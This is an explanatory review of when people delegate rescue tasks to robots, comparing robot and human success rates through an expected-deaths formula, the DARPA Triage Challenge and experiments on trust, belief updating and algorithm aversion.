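# When People Delegate Rescue Tasks to a Robot: The Role of Its Performance Relative to Humans

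## Rescue robots and what it means to delegate to one

A rescue robot is a machine that firefighters, medics or soldiers send into a dangerous place to help save people. An operator steers some of these robots, but autonomous ones choose their own actions during the task, so whoever sends one gives up some control over the rescue. Researchers disagree about how well an autonomous robot must perform, compared with a human rescuer, before people will delegate a rescue to it.

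In a hypothetical case, a warehouse is on fire and one worker is still on the upper floor. The incident commander has two firefighters at the door and an autonomous robot that can climb the stairs, find the worker and pull him out. She has time for only one attempt, and she knows from records of past fires how often a crew brings the victim out alive and how often the robot does.

Delegation means giving a task or a decision to another agent when one could have kept it or given it to someone else. A person who sends a rescue robot is delegating if she could have sent a human crew instead. With no crew within reach, she would have to send the robot however bad it was, and an observer would learn nothing about her standards. When she has both, she can compare them using the robot's relative performance, which is its success rate at the task minus the human's success rate at the same task, in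 percentage points. A robot that saves 75 victims in 100 where crews save 80 has a relative performance of −5 points.

Suppose the robot reaches the worker and a recorded voice tells him to crawl towards the left-hand wall. If he does, he is complying, which means following a robot's instruction. He still acts for himself and can stop or turn back whenever he likes. Compliance is related to delegation, because in both cases someone lets the robot's judgement replace their own, but an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

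Trusting a robot means expecting it to do a task well in a risky situation, which is different from choosing to use it. The commander may trust the robot but send the crew because she trusts them more, or distrust the robot but send it because the stairs are about to collapse. Relying on a robot more than its performance justifies is called overtrust. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity, and study the provisional trust that strangers need when they have to work together in an emergency. They had 22 people, 20 of them members of the public, play firefighters checking a building for gas leaks with two wheeled robots, which experimenters steered. For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes, and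 those participants later reported lower trust than the others. But no participant could call a human partner instead of a robot, so the study does not show whether a drop in trust would have changed anyone's choice between the two.

Stated willingness is what people say they would do, in a survey or an imagined scenario. If surveyed a month before the fire, the commander might have said she would use a robot as soon as it performed as well as a crew. Revealed delegation is what people do when the choice has consequences for them or for others, or feels as if it does. This includes choices in staged emergencies, in which participants believe in a danger that does not exist. On the night of the fire, the commander may still send the crew, even after seeing better figures for the robot. Psychologists would call this algorithm aversion, which is choosing a human over an algorithm that is known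 to succeed more often.

### Which task, and who hands it over

A rescue consists of several tasks, and people can delegate one to a robot and keep the rest. The tasks include finding victims and reporting where they are, showing people a way out that they then walk themselves, and carrying casualties, which leaves them physically dependent on the robot. Another is triage, which means sorting the injured by urgency when there are more than medics can treat at once. Triage involves choosing between people, so someone who would gladly let a robot search a cellar may not want it to rank the wounded.

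The person who decides whether to delegate also varies. A victim can accept a robot's help or wait for a human, and risks their own life either way. A bystander decides for a stranger, often without training. An operator decides minute by minute when to let the robot steer itself. A commander decides for both victims and crew and is responsible for the result. The public decides earlier and less directly, through the equipment and rules it is willing to accept. Applying a finding about one of these groups to another requires justification.

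A rehearsal in Virginia in the summer of 2026 involved several of these relations. Tucker (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, describes a mock pileup of 13 vehicles with some two dozen victims, most of them role players. The team delegated the search to two drones and three four-legged robots, which searched the scene for ten minutes while two medics waited. One robot told a bloodied victim to move both arms, and a victim who follows such an instruction is complying with the robot. An algorithm assessed the injuries and marked victims with coloured pins on a map on the medics' tablets: red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. The medics used the map to divide the first victims between them, then ran in. Their relation to the algorithm is harder to classify, because they delegated the assessment to it but still chose where to run and could have ignored a pin.

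### The expected-deaths benchmark

How good does the robot have to be? For a person who only wants to minimise expected deaths, arithmetic gives the answer. Let there be n victims and m human rescuers, and let each rescuer who goes in face a chance q of dying. Each victim survives with probability p_H if the humans go and p_R if the robot goes. The expected number of deaths is then

with the human crew: n(1 − p_H) + mq

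with the robot: n(1 − p_R)

The robot is the better choice when its line is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

p_R > p_H − qm/n

In the warehouse, one worker is trapped (n = 1) and two firefighters would go in (m = 2). If the crew succeeds 80% of the time (p_H = 0.80) and each firefighter has a 3% risk of death (q = 0.03), the robot needs a success rate of 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 to match the crew's expected death toll. Over a hundred such fires, an average of 20 workers and 6 firefighters would die if crews went in. With a robot at 0.74, an average of 26 workers and no firefighters would die. A robot with a success rate between 0.74 and 0.80 would save fewer workers than the crew, but fewer people would die overall on average.

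The competing views differ on the required margin, which is the relative performance at which a person becomes willing to delegate. It is positive if the robot must be better than the human and negative if it may be worse. For a person who minimises deaths, it equals −qm/n, or −6 points in the warehouse. A commander who will delegate only to a robot that succeeds at least 90 times in 100 has a required margin of +10. If she turns down a robot that succeeds 89 times in 100, she accepts 0.26 expected deaths instead of 0.11.

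The margin depends heavily on the scene. With p_H at 0.80 throughout:

| Victims (n) | Rescuers (m) | Risk to each rescuer (q) | Bar for the robot | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.740 | −6 points |
| 1 | 4 | 3% | 0.680 | −12 points |
| 10 | 2 | 3% | 0.794 | −0.6 points |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.798 | −0.2 points |

So even this person would accept a robot that performs much worse than the crew only when rescuers face a serious risk to save few victims. Otherwise, they want a robot about as good as the crew. Planners already consider the risk to rescuers. Jody Cantu of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Tucker that where airmen might have been exposed to dangerous chemicals, her team would send the robots first so that the medics don't become casualties too.

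The formula makes three assumptions, and a sensible person can reject any of them. First, it assumes that sending the robot puts nobody at risk. If an operator must stand under a cracked wall to keep the signal, the allowance for the robot shrinks. Second, it weighs all lives equally. A commander who counts a firefighter's death as half a victim's, because firefighters accept danger when they join, has a margin of −3 points instead of −6, and one who counts a death in her crew as two victims' deaths has a margin of −12. Third, it treats the success rates as known. Uncertainty that leaves the robot's average at 0.75 would not change the margin, since expected deaths depend only on the average. But a commander who suspects that the 0.75 comes from tidy trials and that real fires are worse has a good reason to assume a lower rate for the robot.

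The comparison also assumes that either the robot or the crew is sent, but not both. Suppose there is time for a second attempt. The robot goes first and succeeds only half the time. When it fails, the crew follows and, because of the delay, saves 60 victims in 100 instead of 80. Expected deaths are then 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.06) = 0.23, fewer than the 0.26 for sending the crew at once. A robot can thus be worth sending first even if its success rate is far below what it would need as the only attempt, provided that a crew can follow when it fails.

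### What rescue robots do in late 2026

Many rescue robots still depend on a human operator. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security had first responders in El Paso assess a four-legged robot that carries cameras, a manipulation arm and, if needed, environmental sensors. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), responders move it into an area remotely and observe from a distance. The robot enters the danger in their place, but they still make the decisions, so they delegate much less to it than people do in the warehouse rescue.

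Of all rescue tasks, carrying people has the least evidence that robots can do it well. In dv.ee's *Грязные игры под Таллинном* (2026), a member of Estonia's volunteer defence league at a contest of ground vehicles near Tallinn says that one of the league's wheeled vehicles suits the evacuation of wounded soldiers, because two fit on its loading platform and ride fairly softly. This is one user's opinion of a remote-controlled vehicle, with no count of casualties moved. Humanoid robots, which might one day carry a person up or down stairs, are further from being ready. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a winning entry that followed voice commands across a field, needed a remote control in the woods, and then collapsed and was taken away on a gurney.

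Robots are much further along at searching. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) reports that robot dogs at a national contest in Guangzhou in October 2026 located trapped people through thick smoke, and that one went through a test in a container at around 140 °C. The fullest public test of searching and triage together was the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge. The Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), held it from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas.

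Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), machines had to find casualties, judge their injuries from a distance and report them. They could not touch casualties or clear rubble, and ground robots had to stay two metres away from casualties. The algorithms that located and ranked casualties had to run without human help, and team members could not even confirm a category that an algorithm proposed. Operators could, however, steer the machines. Four separate tests scored the machines on finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. In the search test, a false alarm lost a team half the points it would earn for finding a casualty, and earlier finds earned more. In further rounds, the machines worked with medics, who did all the treating, and a team earned 15 bonus points if its machines moved autonomously for at least 60% of the time.

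According to DARPA, RoboScout, the University of Maryland team from the Virginia rehearsal, won the $1.5 million grand prize for the most lives saved by medics and machines together. DART finished second even though it had won three of the four separate tests, including the one for finding casualties. A robot's test score may therefore not reflect its value in a rescue.

RoboScout's drones mapped the open ground and its robot dogs went into buildings and cellars. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains that a camera on the robot's arm detects the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat, and software uses those changes to calculate a pulse rate. A second camera follows the chest to count breaths. The team still used manual control for almost 40% of each run, just inside the limit for the bonus. Part of that time may reflect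 caution, since the rules counted every second an operator spent in a marked zone around the controls.

In the final, RoboScout and its medics found all the victims DARPA had placed, while medics without technical help found about half, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by Infobae. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, made a broader claim, quoted by Herschbach (2026) in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, that the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The result does support teams over medics alone in this setting, though some of the difference may come from the drones taking off before the medics arrived, an advantage real drones could well have too. It is less clear how far the result applies to real patients. According to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, the programme's manager,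 Jeremy Pamplin, cautioned that the models learned mostly in simulated conditions and still need checking against data from real trauma patients.

This comparison does not provide the benchmark, however, because it sets medics with robots against medics without them. A commander choosing between a crew and a robot needs the robot's own rate, p_R, alongside the crew's. The separate tests do not provide that comparison either, since they scored machines against the true state of the casualties rather than against a medic on the same course. The rules also excluded uncontrolled fire, extreme heat and hazardous materials from the scenarios, and those are the conditions where q is high and a robot may perform worse than a crew but still result in fewer deaths. A test that could inform the commander's choice would send robots alone and rescuers alone through the same dangerous task and count the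 deaths in each case.

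## The view that delegation follows performance

On the simplest view, people delegate more to a robot the better it performs. A stronger version adds that they switch to the robot at about the point where it matches the human, so the required margin is close to zero. These two claims need different evidence. Suppose two commanders have crews that save 80 victims in 100, but one requires a margin of −6 and the other requires +10. Both would turn down a robot that saves 50 and accept one that saves 95, so both respond to performance. They disagree only about robots that save between 74 and 90.

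An experiment could test both claims at once by telling participants how many victims a human crew saves, describing a robot that saves fewer, as many or more, and letting them choose between the two. A literature search limited to three queries found no rescue experiment of this kind, although one may exist. The closest designs either compare a computer program with health-service staff or vary a robot's performance without stating how well a human performs.

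### Worse, equal and better

*Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the missing experiment. In one of its studies, 153 people in the UK imagined 40 centres where either human staff or an autonomous computer program could decide which patients see a specialist first for non-emergency treatment such as physiotherapy. For each centre, participants saw how a review panel had rated the program relative to the staff, from much worse to much better, on three qualities: avoiding errors, avoiding bias, and making intelligent decisions while communicating well. They then rated which was the more appropriate decision-maker, from −3 (the staff) through 0 (equally appropriate) to +3 (the program).

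When the program and the staff performed equally, participants leaned slightly towards the staff, at −0.24. A lead on any one quality, with the other two level, reversed that preference:

| Quality on which the program leads | Program better | Program much better |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding errors | +0.33 | +0.89 |
| Intelligent decisions and communication | +0.24 | +0.71 |
| Avoiding bias | +0.22 | +0.67 |

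The regression behind these estimates also covers programs that do worse than the staff. Being one step worse on errors alone lowers a program's rating to about −0.80, while a lead of about 0.43 steps on errors cancels the preference for staff (0.24 ÷ 0.56). Ratings therefore followed relative performance in both directions, and the preference switched from staff to the program slightly above parity. Nobody can convert that lead into percentage points, because the panel judged programs "better" without specifying by how much.

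A repeat with 310 people gave nearly the same results. Half read that the centres had to follow strict rules and half read that the centres made their own, but this made no detectable difference to whom they preferred.

People also cared about some kinds of performance more than others. In an earlier experiment, 300 participants judged either staffed or automated centres by their star ratings. An automated centre with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored about the same as a staffed centre with three stars throughout (3.00 against 2.90 on a five-point scale). An automated centre with five stars for compassion and three for everything else still scored lower than that staffed centre.

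All of this evidence is stated willingness about other people's appointments, and none of it involves a robot or an emergency. Participants also rated who was appropriate without delegating anything. Experimenters can make equal performance more concrete by giving both delegates the same record, as in *Hiding Behind Machines*, where they programmed an algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room.

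### What people weigh besides ability

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested a task closer to a rescue in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. They recruited 400 people online to play a game in which a simulated drone searched for targets. Each search offered two locations with different weather and different numbers of targets. Participants could let the drone pick the location, or give up three points to pick it themselves. A successful search earned points and a failed one earned nothing, so anyone who picked the location and failed lost three points overall. High scorers had a chance of an extra $10.

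Half the drones were highly capable. They succeeded every time in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The others succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Participants saw the results of five searches and could judge the drone from those.

The drones also differed in what Xie and colleagues call intention, which here means their attitude to risk. Each drone chose the location with the higher expected utility, and the utility of winning o points was

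U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

with α = 0.8 for cautious drones and α = −0.2 for bold ones. Suppose a highly capable drone can look for two targets in clear weather or five in a thunderstorm, at one point each. The cautious drone compares a utility of 1.00 for the clear location with 0.66 × 1.23 = 0.81 for the storm, and chooses the clear one. The bold drone compares 2.46 with 0.66 × 8.59 = 5.67 and flies into the storm.

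Participants noticed the difference in ability, rating the capable drones at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others at 0.29. The higher they rated a drone's capability, the more likely they were to let it decide. Xie and colleagues don't give a delegation rate for each type of drone, but their regression coefficient allows a rough estimate. Someone who delegates half the time to a drone rated 0.29 would delegate about 55% of the time to one rated 0.52, other things being equal.

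That effect is small, which may be due to the design. Taking control changed only who picked the location, and the same drone still flew there. A participant who doubted the drone's flying would still have had to rely on it after taking over. A commander who keeps a rescue for her crew relies on their ability instead of the robot's, so ability should matter more to her than it did in the game.

Delegation rose with how bold participants thought the drone was if they preferred the riskier location themselves, and fell if they preferred the safer one. Over the full range of the scale, both effects were about twice as large as the effect of capability. General trust predicted delegation poorly because a single rating mixes judgements of capability and attitude to risk. Two people can agree that a drone flies well and still make opposite choices because only one of them likes where it tends to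 go. On a standard score that rewards a model's fit and penalises extra variables, a model with only overall trust did 82 points worse than one that separated capability, attitude to risk and the rest of trust. In a rescue, a commander could think a robot climbs rubble well and still take control because it heads for the crowded, unstable wing when she would start with the safe one.

The same participants then decided whether to delegate mapping and firefighting to the drone, without seeing any results. Their ratings of its capability carried over better to mapping, which also depends on taking photographs in bad weather, while their ratings of its attitude to risk carried over better to firefighting. So people who have watched a robot search may not assume that it can also carry a casualty, but may expect it to take similar risks.

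The most direct support for the view comes from a deception in the study. Xie and colleagues told half the participants that another player, rather than a robot, would choose the drone's location, but the same software made the choices in both groups. Participants who believed they had a human partner reported more trust and thought the partner's decisions were more like their own. However, they did not delegate detectably more often (p = 0.32). With 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference. The test was also limited because the supposed human only chose destinations.

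A later study, *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025), tested whether a robot's manner can make up for poor performance. Its 373 Italian participants built a virtual tower of four pieces by giving orders to a small humanoid robot, and after each order they watched a video of the robot carrying it out. For some participants the robot finished the tower, and for others it failed. The robot either did only what they asked or also moved the next piece unasked. It was either cheerful or sullen, and the sullen version complained that moving the pieces was boring. Afterwards, participants rated how much of a new tower they would leave to the robot, on a five-level scale.

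Willingness to delegate averaged 3.91 for robots that had succeeded and 2.64 for robots that had failed, a large difference. (The paper describes the scale as running from full autonomy at 1 to full control at 5, but treats higher scores as more delegation, so the researchers presumably reversed it.) The robot's personality had no detectable effect of its own on delegation. It changed how much people liked the robot, but liking the robot was unrelated to delegating to it. People's judgement of whether the robot could do the job accounted for a little under half of the effect of the robot's performance.

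Competence mattered more when a cheerful robot acted on its own initiative. Participants gave it 4.15 after a success and 2.16 after a failure if it acted unasked, compared with 3.27 and 3.03 if it only followed orders. This makes sense, since a person who directs every move can correct an incompetent robot. It also suggests that performance may matter more with autonomous rescue robots than with the remotely operated ones that responders use today. The pattern needs another test, though, because it didn't hold for the sullen robot. That robot averaged about 4.1 after a success and less than 2.8 after a failure, which contradicts Cantucci and colleagues' statement that competence made no difference when the robot was sullen.

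The study is limited as evidence about rescue because participants risked nothing and saw the robot succeed or fail only once, which is a much cruder signal than a success rate. Even so, robot competence, autonomy, personality and the two kinds of trust together explained only 18% of the variation in delegation, so participants who saw the same robot often made different choices.

### How a record becomes a belief

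People can respond only to how well they believe a robot performs. They may base that belief on published figures or on watching the robot work, and both sources distort it.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training interpret published performance figures. They showed 101 participants real results for 16 household tasks, such as taking a can out of a refrigerator. Depending on the trial, participants saw the robot's estimated success rate, its record on a similar task, descriptions of how it might fail or had failed, or no information, and then watched it attempt the task. The higher the success rate, the more participants trusted the robot to do the task alone and the more comfortable they were with it doing so at home.

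Participants were less good at using the robot's estimated success rate to predict the outcome. When they saw the rate, their expectations matched the outcome 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who expected success every time would probably have done slightly better. This comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. When participants were most confident in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. A rescue service that publishes a 76% success rate might therefore find that some people treat the robot as almost certain to succeed.

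Most participants also found descriptions of failures useful, although these didn't make them any more comfortable with the robot. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, and one worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. A success rate doesn't show how a robot fails. Two robots may have the same rate even if one fails by not finding casualties and the other by dropping them on the stairs. The commander can still send a crew if the robot doesn't find a casualty, but a casualty who is dropped may die.

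*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people learn about an AI's performance by watching it. The 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. In every round, they could answer themselves or delegate to a simulated AI system. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to be right next time. Correct answers could earn them a bonus, so the study recorded actual decisions to delegate, with small stakes.

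The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let m be the current estimate of the success rate and f the latest outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let t be the number of outcomes seen so far, including this one, and let n₀ be the weight of the person's initial opinion, measured in imagined past attempts. Bayes' rule changes the estimate by

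(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

To find n₀, the researchers asked participants in advance how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

Suppose the commander thinks that a new robot saves 70 victims in 100, and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had seen nine rescues. If the robot succeeds on its first mission, Bayes' rule raises her estimate by (1 − 0.70) / (9 + 1) = 0.03, to 73%. If it fails, her estimate drops by 7 points, to 63%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but on average only 52% as far as Bayes' rule implies. At that rate, the commander's estimate would rise to 71.6% after a success or fall to 66.4% after a failure.

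If the robot keeps succeeding, a commander who follows Bayes' rule would put its success rate above the crew's 80% after five missions. A commander who updates her estimate only 52% as far would be at about 76% by then and would need 17 successes in a row to pass 80%. This extrapolates from the result, since participants saw only ten outcomes per task. Even if she required no margin over the crew, she could turn down a better robot for a dozen missions. An observer who knew the robot's record but not her belief would wrongly conclude that she required a wide margin. Her slow updating would also lead her to keep using a robot for some time after its performance had declined.

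Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also partly carried over between tasks, even though its accuracy on grammar is no guide to its accuracy on travel. Participants whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates about three points higher. People who see a robot dog search well might therefore give it some undeserved credit for triage.

In the third study, people lost money if they judged a robot wrongly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, gave 326 participants $10 each and had them place three $2 bets, each on either a robot arm putting a bottle in the bin or a coin toss. Betting on the robot made financial sense for participants who thought it succeeded more than half the time. The researchers combined each choice with the participant's confidence in it to get a score from −5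 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). After the first bet, participants watched the robot succeed, fail, or fail and then succeed. Two more successes followed.

The score rose by 1.31 on average when the robot succeeded. It fell by 3.40 when the robot pushed the bottle around without gripping it and by 2.46 when it froze. Bayes' rule also produces a larger reaction to failure whenever people start out fairly optimistic, so the difference need not reflect unfair treatment of robots. The commander's estimate, for example, rose by 3 points after a success and would have dropped by 7 after a failure.

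Failures that looked competent affected the score much less. When the robot smoothly put a reusable thermos in the bin instead of the bottle, the score barely changed (+0.19), and 42% of participants thought it had done the task. The evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak and fell just short of the researchers' threshold. If the effect is real, it is worrying for rescue work, because people might stay confident in a robot that smoothly marks the wrong casualty as low priority.

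Participants' confidence in the robot recovered quickly. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the researchers found no evidence that the effect differed from that of a success with no prior failure. By the end, participants again saw the robot as reliable, whichever failure they had watched, without any apology or explanation from it. However, the task was harmless, and in a real rescue a second attempt can't help a victim who has died because of the delay.

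### The unstated human comparison

Most of these experiments vary how well the robot does but leave out how well a human would do, so the results cannot establish anyone's required margin. In the household study, for example, a person who trusts a robot with a 76% success rate to take a can out of a refrigerator may be accepting one that is more than 20 points worse than they are, since almost any adult can do the task. They may think avoiding the chore is worth a dropped can, but the same person might refuse a rescue robot that was only one point worse than a human crew.

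But the objection does little to weaken the claim that people respond to performance. With the crew's rate fixed at 80%, a robot that improves from 70% to 85% gains 15 points both in absolute terms and relative to the crew. An experiment that varies only the robot's rate can therefore show that people delegate more as the robot improves, provided their idea of the human's performance stays the same, but it cannot show at what point they switch.

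Participants also seem to make the comparison without being told to. Three of the 14 people who watched the soup-can robot said that a robot worth having should be roughly as capable as a human. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the human alternative to the AI was the participant. A ten-point rise in a person's estimate of the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a ten-point rise in their confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. If people cared only about the gap between the two, the regression coefficients would be equal and opposite. They are close to that (0.19 and −0.15), and the estimates are probably too imprecise to show a difference in size. Self-confidence is a rough substitute for a success rate, but one would expect this pattern if delegation follows relative performance.

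The objection about low stakes is harder to answer. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of robots for household tasks, found that people wanted to be more involved when they thought a task was riskier, and when a robot rather than a human helped them. Among participants who stressed that the tasks were low-risk, over 90% ranked a fully autonomous robot or one they could program themselves first. If risk makes people less willing to delegate at every level of performance, they could still respond to a rescue robot's success rate but require a higher one before letting it act alone.

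Some evidence from search-and-rescue tests suggests that people respond to performance. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), operators took part in 16 test missions, intervening in some and leaving the robots to work alone in others. After watching the autonomous missions, they reported that the robots seemed more competent and that they trusted them more, and they were less likely to intervene later. Although these were test courses with objects to find and no one in danger, the operators' reasons for taking over fit the view well. They stepped in to speed up the search, to get robots across rough ground and to send them first to the areas where they expected to find most, all parts of the job that they thought they could do better.

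## The view that people want a robot to be clearly better than a human

On this view, a robot must perform clearly better than a human before people will delegate a rescue task to it. Several experiments suggest that many people would not switch to a robot as soon as they knew it outperformed a human crew. Many participants who knew that an algorithm succeeded more often than a human still chose the human, and people tolerated much less danger from self-driving cars than from human drivers.

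The term algorithm aversion comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and researchers have since used it loosely, sometimes for any dislike of algorithms. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* and settled on the strict one, which requires the person to know that the algorithm succeeds more often. That definition excludes some rescue choices that increase expected deaths. If the warehouse robot saves 78 victims in 100 and the crew saves 80, a commander who sends the crew is not algorithm-averse by this definition, but she accepts more expected deaths (0.26 instead of 0.22) because the two firefighters who go in might also die.

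### Seventy per cent against sixty

Filiz and colleagues tested 143 students at a German university in November 2020. Each student played a businessperson who offers a service to customers, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A draw from ten playing cards, which the students could see, decided whether it did. Seven of the cards were winning cards if the student had chosen the algorithm, and six if the student had chosen the experts. The researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a test on the rules.

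The experiment used six services, and each student saw only one. Before choosing, students rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 46% (11 of 24) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 48% (12 of 25) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 55% (12 of 22) |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | 39% (9 of 23) |
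| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 24% (6 of 25) |

Overall, 56 students (39%) chose the experts. They were chosen more often in the three gravest scenarios (49%) than in the other three (29%; p = 0.014). The researchers had predicted the reverse, expecting people to think harder about grave decisions and so choose the worse option less often.

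Choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average, since the expected bonus was 0.70 × €4 = €2.80 with the algorithm and 0.60 × €4 = €2.40 with the experts. In a rescue, the same gap would mean ten fewer victims saved in every hundred attempts. If commanders chose between robot and human in the same proportions as the students chose between algorithm and experts in the grave scenarios, they would save about 0.507 × 70 + 0.493 × 60 = 65 victims in 100, about five fewer than if they all sent the robot.

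The students faced no such loss. They risked the same 40 cents whether the story was about a medical scan or a recipe, so the experiment shows how a serious story affects a choice with small real stakes. The stories also differed in how established the technology was. Computers already forecast the weather well, while self-driving cars were still immature in 2020, and those impressions may have influenced some students. When the researchers regrouped the scenarios by how established the technology was, they found a somewhat smaller difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). With only six scenarios, it is hard to separate the effect of seriousness from that of the technology's maturity.

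A group choosing between two human experts, one at 70% and one at 60%, would also have helped. Some people would probably pick the worse expert out of carelessness or a preference for the underdog, and their share should be subtracted from the 39% before attributing the rest to the use of an algorithm. This correction would not obviously explain why the share was 20 points higher in the grave scenarios.

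### From one choice to a required margin

Each student made only one choice between the experts and an algorithm with a ten-point lead, which shows whether their required margin was above ten points but not what it was. Three in five students overall chose the algorithm, but just over half (36 of 71) did in the grave scenarios. Some who chose it might have accepted an algorithm slightly worse than the experts. Those who chose the experts could include people who would have switched at 75% and people who would refuse an algorithm that never failed. To measure the margin, an experimenter could offer each person a series of algorithms, with success rates from 50% to 100%, and note where they switch.

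Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, came closer to measuring a margin, although they studied cars and expressed the result as a ratio. They asked 1,048 people in South Korea and China whether they could accept traffic risks of different sizes, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants judged human drivers and others judged self-driving cars. For each group, the researchers estimated how large a risk a given share of people would accept. Half of the Koreans judging human drivers accepted about 10 deaths a year per million people, while half of those judging self-driving cars accepted only 2.2, a ratio of about 4.5. The ratio was highest for deaths. Averaged over several such shares, it was 5.5 in Korea and 4.7 in China, compared with 4.0 and 2.4 for injuries and 3.5 in both countries for property damage.

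Crews in the warehouse fail in 20 rescues out of 100, so a robot five times as safe would fail in 4, a required margin of +16 points. But no single ratio fits both studies. The German algorithm failed 30 times in 100 and the experts 40 times, so the algorithm was only 1.3 times as safe, yet 13 of the 25 students in the driving scenario chose it.

People's stated limits are also stricter than the risks they live with. About 85 people per million died on Korean roads each year, more than eight times the risk that half of the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, yet Koreans kept driving. The ratio between the limits for the two kinds of car is more credible than either limit if people overstate their strictness about equally for both.

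Liu and colleagues then checked the ratio by describing a taxi ride to Korean students, who rated their willingness to ride from 1 to 10. Willingness averaged 6.12 for a taxi with an average human driver and 4.64 for an equally safe self-driving taxi. Another group read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, and their average of 5.58 was not detectably different from the average for the human driver. This supports the claim that parity is not enough. It gives less support to the figure of five, because nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe, and a smaller safety advantage might have been enough to close the gap.

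Part of the margin may come from people overrating their own performance. According to *Safer than the average human*, a survey of drivers, most want self-driving cars to be safer than they believe their own driving to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Most also believe they drive better than average. Similarly, a rescue commander who believes her crew saves 90 victims in 100, when it saves 80, could want a robot only as good as her crew and still reject any that saves fewer than 90. She would appear to require a margin of +10.

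### Driverless ambulances

Surveys about ambulances are closer to rescue because respondents imagine being the patient. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Study Participants Less Willing to Ride in Driverless Ambulances* (2017) describes three online studies of 1,028 US adults in total (102, 134 and 792). Participants imagined calling 911 in a medical emergency. The ambulance that arrived either had a driver in front and one paramedic in the back, or drove itself while two paramedics cared for the patient.

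People were less willing to ride in the driverless ambulance. The university announced that about half of the adults were "significantly less willing" to board it, but statistical significance describes a difference between averages and can't be used to count people. Stephen Rice, one of the researchers, told the university more clearly that about half of the participants were negative towards the autopilot. In Science Friday's *Would You Be On Board With a Self-Driving Ambulance?*, he added that quite a few would absolutely refuse to ride. These statements don't give the drop in points on a scale, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.5 points for taxis.

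The surveys are weak evidence about how much better than a human a robot must be before people accept it. In the university's description, the two versions differ in who drives and how many paramedics attend, and it doesn't mention crash rates or journey times. Rice argued on the radio that a driverless ambulance would be safer, faster and smoother, but those were his own arguments for the idea. A respondent who cared only about performance could still refuse the autopilot if they assumed it drove worse than a human. Anyone citing these surveys as proof that people reject an equal or better machine would first need to check the original questionnaires for performance figures. The surveys do show that the offer of a second paramedic did not overcome many people's reluctance about the driving.

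*Does Length of Ride, Gender or Nationality Affect Willingness to Ride* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with over 1,000 Indian and American participants, found that people were less willing to take a longer ride in an automated ambulance. This fits the idea that they were thinking about danger, since a longer trip leaves more time for a crash, but it also fits an emotional explanation, since they would spend more time feeling uneasy.

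Reluctance was associated with emotion. Winter, Keebler and colleagues (2018), in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Driverless Ambulances*, had participants match their feelings to one of six facial expressions. Anger statistically accounted for women's lower willingness. Among men, fear was associated with refusing and happiness with accepting. This kind of analysis cannot show whether the feelings or the decisions came first. Someone may be angry because they have already decided that the ambulance is dangerous.

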